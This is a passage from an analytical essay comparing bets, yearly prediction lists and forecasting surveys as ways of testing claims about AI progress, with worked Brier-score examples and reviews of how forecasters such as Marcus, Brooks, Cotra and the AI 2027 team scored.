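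Alexander is not on record calling betting a duty either, but deBoer tried to hold him to one anyway. In the challenge, which a reader copied to Astral Codex Ten, deBoer noted that Alexander follows prediction markets closely and that these rest on the idea that people predict better with money on the line. But someone can believe that without promising to accept every bet. Alexander's stakes on AI are small, although he has bet heavily on other subjects. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 on whether a repeated poll would keep favoring a natural origin for Covid. He had once turned down a $100,000 bet with Rootclaim, a group that offers large wagers on disputed facts, as "too much money" (Scene Wiki's *Rootclaim*).

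Christiano was also enthusiastic about betting, but he didn't go as far as saying that people must bet on their claims. In *Of arguments and wagers*, Christiano (2014) described a way to settle arguments through betting, and he still found it very interesting when he reposted it in 2020. Marcus came closer to requiring bets when he and Wadhwa told Musk to bet or admit that his forecasts were hunches.

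The table sets these statements beside the strict count of AI bets.

| Person | What they wrote about betting | AI bets agreed | Most they could lose | How practice compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A rule for everyone | 5 | $7,850 | Matches, with no loss yet to test payment |
| Tabarrok | A rule for everyone who forecasts in public | 0 | | No AI bet on record |
| Hanson | A rule for everyone, mainly as listeners | 0 | | No AI bet on record |
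| Marcus | A rule for everyone, applied to Musk | 1 | $2,000 | Matches, with two more offers |
| Colbourn | A rule for himself and for people who dismiss the danger | 2 | €10,000 and $250 | Matches |
| Yudkowsky | Praise only | 1 | $100 | Goes beyond what he wrote |
| Alexander | No statement of a duty on record | 1 | $100 | Also helped to make the *AI 2027* team's two bets |
| Christiano | Praise only | 0 | | About a dozen bets under the loose rule |

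How strongly people endorsed betting is a poor guide to whether they bet on AI. Barnett has made as many AI bets as Caplan, though there is no record of Barnett calling betting a duty. Hanson and Tabarrok, who supplied much of the argument for betting, have made no AI bets.

### Reasons for not betting

The most common complaint about these bets is that the money is too small to matter. One of Caplan's readers compared a $100 bet over five years to risking "one family dinner every half-decade". Another noted that Caplan's oath forbids winners to shame losers, which also removes most of the embarrassment. Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, based his objection on Caplan's own theory of "rational irrationality". In that theory, people think more rationally as their personal stakes rise, so a tiny bet should be weak evidence of what they really think. Cowen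 compares such bets to cheering for a sports team.

A simple calculation supports Cowen's point. Suppose someone values the attention from a bet at $50. If each side stakes $100 at even odds, this person comes out ahead on average if their chance of winning is above 25%. If each side stakes $10,000, the threshold is 49.75%. So a small bet can attract someone who expects to lose it, and half of the AI bets have $1,100 or less at stake.

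Tabarrok replied on Marginal Revolution that small bets change what people say, because they have to state a claim precisely enough to lose. A commenter on Bet On It added that even a little money shows that both sides take the matter seriously. The AI bets support this only in part. Barnett did not check in advance how hard his milestones were, even with money at stake, but losing led him to explain publicly where he had gone wrong.

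Larger stakes wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Alexander said he based his Covid bet at least as much on how rarely decisive evidence turns up years after an event as on the evidence about Covid itself.

Agreeing on terms also takes time. Caplan says he and Karnofsky spent about a month on theirs. If Karnofsky put his chance of winning at 25% and spent ten hours on the wording, his expected profit would be 0.25 × $5,000 − 0.75 × $1,000 = $500, or $50 an hour, payable as late as 2045. A commenter on *Wanna bet?* concluded that trivial bets aren't worth the effort except as practice, and that larger ones invite hidden loopholes and costly disputes.

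But terms don't have to take a month to write. MacAskill and Moll took about two days, and others can now copy *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. Writing them is also useful in itself, because people often discover while doing it that they don't disagree.

Some people object to the custom of betting itself. *Wanna bet?* borrows the slang of traders and gamblers, who say that someone who bets readily "has gamble", and encourages readers to quote odds on both sides of almost anything. Hanson listed reasons why this looks bad outside those circles. In casual conversation, offering a bet can make someone seem too earnest, hostile to a person they should treat as an ally, or motivated by profit. He thought that giving the winnings to charity might not help, because it still brings money into a conversation that people like to think of as unselfish. AI bettors seem to disagree, since two of the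 four largest bets send the winnings to charity whoever wins.

The economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib in December 2024 why he doesn't bet. At his age he cares much more about time and peace of mind than money, and winning $50 from a friend would make him feel bad for the friend. He said winning a bet against Musk would be a "nightmare", because hostile readers would then demand bets with him and taunt him if he refused. Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, thought that Cowen, who had over 20 times his Twitter followers, must find the constant challenges exhausting. One of Sumner's readers replied that asking hostile readers to put up money is a good way to make them stop. This may work on strangers, but the famous person would still have to arrange the bets and collect the money.

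Sumner also objects that betting encourages what he calls the "cult of prediction". He thinks recessions and large swings in inflation are mostly unforecastable, and that economists should be judged on whether they know which policies work. Much of the AI debate is also about what people should do, such as whether governments should halt development, and a bet can't settle that. The objection is weaker against people who publish dates for AGI, since they are already making predictions.

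A critic on Overcoming Bias worried that pressure to bet would discourage people from developing ideas that are probably wrong but valuable if right, because they would lose most bets at even odds. The AI bettors have largely solved this problem by betting at uneven odds, as Ellen did when he bet on a crash.

### Investing or borrowing instead

Cowen mainly argues that people have already placed their real bets through their investments, careers and use of time. He asked whether commentators should have to reveal their portfolios. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan answered that an index fund combines bets on economic policy, the economy's resilience and much else, and reveals an investor's views on them only as they affect share prices. A wager can isolate one question. Caplan is right about most AI disputes, because no share pays out if an AI can write a good novel by 2027. But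 someone who expects AI companies to prosper can reasonably buy their shares instead of betting.

Careers are harder to dismiss as evidence of seriousness. Kokotajlo told Grilo that he had made his small prepaid bets only to prove he was serious, which he hoped his other actions already showed. His years of forecasting AI and warning about it support him. But a career shows much less about whether someone expects AGI in 2028 or 2035 than about whether they take the subject seriously. A bet with a deadline can distinguish those two forecasts, although Kokotajlo's small prepaid bets did so only weakly because they were nearly loans.

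Caplan argues that people who expect doom ought to borrow heavily. Kokotajlo does borrow. He told Grilo that his family had deliberately not paid off its student loans, and that he had financed a car over as long a period as possible instead of paying cash. He expected to gain from such loans because he did not expect to have to repay them. He would have accepted another $10,000 at low interest if offered, but he found the subject unpleasant and hadn't looked for a loan.

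By his own reasoning, Kokotajlo should have borrowed more. His not doing so looks like ordinary procrastination, as when people who believe in saving for retirement don't fill in the forms. Caplan also assumes that a pessimist would want to enjoy the final years, but Kokotajlo and Colbourn mostly wanted money for their work.

Long bets also tie up money if the bettors pay in advance. Suppose two people each put $1,000 into an account that earns nothing for ten years, after which the winner takes the full $2,000. Invested at 5% a year, $1,000 would have grown to about $1,629, so each person needs more than an 81% chance of winning to expect to do better by betting. Over 20 years it would have grown to $2,653, so even someone certain to win would do better not to bet. The website Long Bets avoids this by investing the stakes for charity, but LessWrong users cite Jeff Kaufman's argument that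 it still gives people poor incentives to make long-term bets.

This is a better explanation of why few AI bettors use Long Bets than of why few people bet. Most AI bettors keep the use of their money and accept the risk that the loser won't pay. People who don't know each other well may not want either arrangement.

### Whether a low count shows insincerity

A low count would be good evidence of insincerity if people regularly turned down bets that looked profitable given their own published forecasts. Six offers in the strict count were not accepted. Kokotajlo, Alexander and deBoer turned down four of these between them, and none of those four refusals contradicts what the person had said about AI.

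Musk's silence over Marcus's two offers looks worse because his own forecast seemed to make the $1 million offer a good bet for him. But there is no record of Musk saying that people should bet on their beliefs, and he receives more challenges than Sumner or Cowen, so his silence is only weak evidence that he held the forecast loosely.

There are few bets mainly because people make few offers. The strict count has only 22 offers, most of which led to a bet. The rules that Caplan and LessWrong users wrote help explain why offers are rare, because they mostly cover how to respond when someone else proposes a bet. Someone who never receives an offer can follow them without ever betting, as Hanson may have done.

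The low number of offers can't rule out insincerity, because insincere people would also avoid making them. But in the best-documented failed attempts to bet, such as those of Christiano and Yudkowsky and of Kokotajlo and Grilo, people looked for a bet and couldn't find a question. A bet needs two people who disagree about something measurable, before a deadline both can accept, while the money will still be worth having. Few of the many opponents in the AI debate form such pairs, and this explains most of the low count better than insincerity does.

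The strongest evidence to the contrary is that Grilo privately messaged prominent people unsuccessfully. But without their names or replies, nobody can check whether they had the same reasons as Kokotajlo or no reasons at all.

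## Yearly predictions and forecasting surveys as substitutes

Someone who can't find an opponent for a bet can still publish a forecast for readers to check later. Several people in the AI debate do this every year, and a survey on AI progress in 2025 collected such forecasts from hundreds of people.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they rate at 70% come true. The Brier score measures accuracy by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

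Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events, and seven of them happen. Ana gives 90% to five events, of which four happen, and 60% to the other five, of which three happen. Ben gives 70% to all ten.

| Forecast | Gaps for events that happened | Gaps for events that didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 90% on five events | 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 | 1 × 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Ana, 60% on five events | 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 | 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 | 1.20 |
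| Ben, 70% on ten events | 7 × 0.3² = 0.63 | 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 | 2.10 |

Ana's ten gaps add up to 2.05, so her score is 0.205. Ben's is 0.21. Ben is perfectly calibrated and Ana is a little overconfident at 90%, yet she scores slightly better because she could tell the more likely events from the less likely ones.

Ten events are too few to rank the two of them. If the one 90% prediction Ana got wrong had come true, her score would have been 0.125.

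The Brier score also gives people a reason to state the probability they believe. If Ana thinks an event has a 70% chance and states a probability q, her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.7. By contrast, accepting a bet at 4:1 odds would show only that she puts the chance above 20%.

### Alexander's lists and contest

Scott Alexander began publishing yearly predictions with probabilities in 2014, on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. After each year ended, he grouped them by confidence level and counted how many in each group had come true. This tests calibration directly, but most of his predictions were about politics, the economy or his own life, and few were about AI.

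From 2022 he turned the exercise into a contest open to readers. The 2023 round had 50 questions. One was whether an AI image generator would win his bet with Vitor by the end of that year, so Edwin Chen's team had to judge the pictures in January 2024. Later rounds moved to Metaculus. Because a contest scores everyone on the same questions, it can show who forecasts better, which separate lists on different subjects can't.

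### Marcus's lists and the dispute over 2024

Gary Marcus's lists are entirely about AI, but they give no numerical probabilities. He made seven predictions about GPT-4 on Christmas Day 2022, before OpenAI released it, and seven about 2024 in a tweet that March. He judged the seven for 2024 "pretty much right on the money" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, with a possible asterisk for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced but not yet released. He admitted that in other forecasts he had been wrong about investors' appetite for OpenAI and had overstated how disillusioned people would become.

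Marcus claimed a score of seven out of seven and asked a critic to check it. The critic gave him 3.25.

| Prediction for 2024 | Critic's mark | What they disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | The critic counted more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Whether reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Nothing |
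| Very little moat, or lasting advantage over rivals | 0.8 | How much it mattered that the leading companies had stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Nothing |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Whether companies' trials count as adoption |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Whether chipmakers' profits count |

Marcus called the review uncharitable. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, because he had chosen it as his yardstick when most people thought it was imminent, and it hadn't appeared. His argument on that point is the stronger one. In January 2024, one forecasting market gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving before 2025, for a Brier score of 0.58 (lower is better). Had Marcus given it a 20% chance, he would have scored 0.04. Because he gave no probability, nobody can say how much credit he deserves for going against the crowd.

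The critic is right about the number of models, since 20 is well outside the range of 7 to 10. The argument over adoption can't be settled because the prediction is ambiguous. One reader took "modest lasting corporate adoption" to mean adoption that is modest and lasts, but it could also mean that only a little of the adoption will last. Someone betting against Marcus would probably have asked him which he meant.

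For 2025 Marcus sorted his predictions into high, medium and low confidence. Some were hard to get wrong, such as the prediction that unreliability would "continue to haunt generative AI". The riskier ones included a medium-confidence prediction that 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion in October. The easiest prediction to check is probably that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, since it used the bet's definitions.

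Marcus has also made a list for 2029, and traders are forecasting nine of its items on Manifold. In *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, the market's creator calls Marcus's grading of his 2024 list "somewhat debatable" and plans to settle the questions by general consensus instead. The creator has promised not to bet on them, so this list has a more independent judge than Marcus's earlier ones had.

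### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, has made the longest commitment. On January 1, 2018, he published more than 40 dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well but that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

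Brooks predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or not in his lifetime, without giving probabilities. He later marks each prediction accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Most of his predictions take the "no earlier than" form, which is wrong only if the event happens before the given year. For example, he predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. That prediction will be accurate if such a robot arrives in 2028, later or never. His "by" predictions are riskier. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of failing.

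Brooks's best AI prediction, made in 2018, was that the field would agree on its "next big thing" beyond deep learning no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, became that next big thing in 2023. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the technology would be. Some people would dispute that language models go beyond deep learning, since they are an example of it.

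Brooks judges his own predictions fairly strictly, but he allowed himself some leeway in mid-2026, when *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* graded seven of them before their dates had passed. He marked six as correct and admitted that the seventh, regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026, had been too optimistic. One of the six was that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He had meant taxis with no human help, but he also counted services like Waymo's, where staff can advise a car remotely, which made it easier for the prediction to fail. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so his early verdict seems likely to hold.

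He has also added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived sooner than he expected but, in his view, are not what companies had promised. An opponent might well count some of these as losses. Nineteen of his 2018 predictions remain open, including five marked "not in my lifetime".

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded its own 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can learn little about forecasting skill from this 48% hit rate unless they know how likely each prediction seemed beforehand, because the same rate would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties.

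Sometimes a reader grades the predictions instead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks the major predictions in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which none of the forecasters who grade themselves seems to have done.

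### Cotra's numbers

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, registered her forecasts for 2025 in an AI Digest survey on December 13, 2024, and came third out of about 420 people. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and far too pessimistic about revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of about $17 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

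For 2026 she gave a median and a range for each of several quantities. One was the length of the programming tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, up from just under five. By early March she thought 24 hours was clearly too low. Her median for the three companies' annualized revenue in December was $110 billion, with an 80% chance of more than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

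She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. If exactly eight of the ten match her expectations, she will be perfectly calibrated and her Brier score will be 0.16. One of the five she doubted was writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. In the summer of 2026 she decided this forecast had failed, but when she checked it for *Hurtling through 2026*, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

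Yearly scores, like ordinary bets, can't show whose estimate of catastrophe was better. She put a 0.5% chance on humans permanently losing control of AI by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, the forecast adds 0.000025 to her total of squared gaps. A forecast of 5% would add 0.0025. That is ten times her probability, but the difference in score would be negligible beside the other items on any list.

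### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

*AI 2027* described events month by month, which let Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, later measure how far reality lagged behind it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 0.65.

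The figure depends on how the 15 numerical predictions are averaged. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Because seven of the predictions were about computing power, the team averaged within each category first to keep that one from dominating, and got between 58% and 66%. The team chose the method that made its own scenario look worse, which is some reason to trust the grading.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

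Critics could accept the arithmetic and still object to the 65% total. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that the total mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, and that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much as *AI 2027* had predicted. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied that revenue, which does reflect real use, had since passed the scenario's forecast.

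*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside check, was more favorable. It found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and called this one month behind. Since the scenario came out in early April, about five months of predicted progress had taken six months, a pace of roughly 83%.

The team raised its own estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to a range of 70% to 90% in August. Part of the change came from grading a different set of predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the slow coding test, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The team's biggest numerical error was its prediction about public concern over AI. The scenario also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would pull the country's AI projects together by the middle of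 2026.

### The team's changes of date

A scenario describes only one possible future, so the team also publishes the dates its members expect, which have changed a great deal. The table gives Kokotajlo's median date for two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so capable that the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones working without AI.

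| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The forecast dates had moved later during 2025, but AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date for the automated coder more than a year earlier. The change in November came after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

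Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even the version of the team's model with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast earned a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. The team itself published the figure and is looking for the error in its model. But it also changed its forecasts substantially because of one report, and METR thought any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 was plausible.

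In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people are overreacting and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also argues that much of the news should have changed people's minds months earlier.

Since August the team's dates have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. This makes sense for a group that wants to persuade governments and companies to slow it down. If the group succeeds, the forecast will no longer apply, so nobody will be able to grade the dates.

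### The AI Digest survey

The survey Cotra entered is the largest scored set of forecasts from people close to this debate. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of its 421 participants, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

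The survey had 11 questions about the end of 2025. Five were about benchmarks, four about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were, and one each about revenue and public concern. For the seven numerical questions, forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
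|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
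| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating to medium | 60% likely | Yes | |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical weapons rating to high | 30% likely | Yes | |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | 65% likely | Yes | |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | 40% likely | No result | |

Forecasters did well on benchmarks overall, although they underestimated scores on hacking by 20 points and on everyday computer tasks by almost 13. They overestimated the software test score by seven points. They expected only a little over half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct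 figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected public concern to reach more than three times its actual level.

Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result. That average is close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration, but it combines good results on benchmarks with poor ones on revenue. With only seven outcomes, a mistake shared by many forecasters could also skew it.

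On the three ratings that OpenAI raised, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much. Most of the error came from the question on biological and chemical weapons, where forecasters doubted that AI would soon give non-experts much help. The persuasion question had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

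People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, and the small difference could easily be chance, so the survey did not settle who is right about timelines. One reason may be that the two groups disagree less about AI's test scores than about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil both follow benchmarks closely, but Erdil considers them much weaker evidence than Lifland does of how soon AI will replace workers.

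AI Digest's second round, for 2026, closed on January 25 and has no results yet because the questions run to the end of the year. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports how the AI Futures Project's staff did in the first round. Out of 413 participants, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Lifland also took part but stayed anonymous, because he was in charge of deciding the results and choosing the scoring method. Most of the answers were public numbers, which left him little room for bias.

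### Surveys of experts

Other panels made larger errors, nearly all of them underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

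The most dramatic miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this progress, in July 2025, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". None of Marcus's yearly lists included that remark, which shows that such lists can leave out a forecaster's worst judgments.

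Forecasts can also go out of date almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel in April and May to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours in April.

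### Lists and surveys compared with bets

The table compares these forecasts with the bets that meet the strict rule.

| | AI claims tested | Probabilities | Judge | Cost of being wrong | Opponent agreed the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bets | 4 settled bets, on 3 separate questions | Only odds | Named in some | $100 to $750 so far | Yes |
| Alexander's lists | A few a year | Yes | Alexander | Reputation | No |
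| Marcus's lists | 7 for 2024, 25 for 2025 | Confidence levels for 2025 only | Marcus | Reputation | No |
| Brooks's scorecard | Over 40 since 2018, including spaceflight | No | Brooks | Reputation | No |
| Cotra's forecasts | 11 for 2025, 19 for 2026 | Yes | AI Digest for 2025, Cotra for 2026 | Reputation | No |
| *AI 2027* grading | 15 numerical predictions for 2025 | No | The team | Reputation | No |
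| AI Digest survey | 10 of 11 for 2025 | Yes | The organizers | A place in the ranking | No |

Yearly prediction lists and forecasting surveys test far more claims than bets do. AI Digest got results on ten questions in one year, while the bets have produced three separate tests in almost 19 years. The best lists also give probabilities, so readers can see whether a forecast missed and by how much.

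Bets are stronger than yearly predictions or surveys mainly because an opponent has to accept the question. Most of the points Marcus lost with his critic depended on what his words meant, whereas he and Brundage had to agree on their ten tasks before they had a bet. An opponent also steers the question toward a point of disagreement. But having an opponent doesn't guarantee good terms, as Barnett's milestones showed, and a survey can get clear answers without one if it asks about published numbers.

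The penalties for losing a bet and for publishing a wrong prediction differ less than they appear to. The four losing bettors owed a total of $1,850, which most of them could easily afford. A prominent forecaster who has to publish a bad score every January may find that more painful than losing $500. But forecasters choose their own predictions and usually score them too, so they can avoid the embarrassment more easily.

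### Who publishes lists and who bets

The table of individual totals lists nineteen people who have offered or accepted a bet on AI under the strict rule. Three of them, Marcus, Alexander and Kokotajlo, have also published sets of dated predictions and later graded them. Fifteen have agreed to bets but have no such set on record, although several, including Barnett, have published single forecasts. DeBoer has neither an agreed bet nor a set of predictions.

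The table includes only people who offered or agreed to a bet, so it is almost inevitable that none of the 19 publishes lists of predictions without betting. Brooks and Cotra, who are not in the table, publish and grade their predictions and have no AI bet on record.

When the EA Forum reposted Cotra's 2026 forecasts, a reader proposed bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines and asked whether any would suit them both. There is no record of an answer, but the Forum's staff had copied the post from her blog and warned that she might not see the comments.
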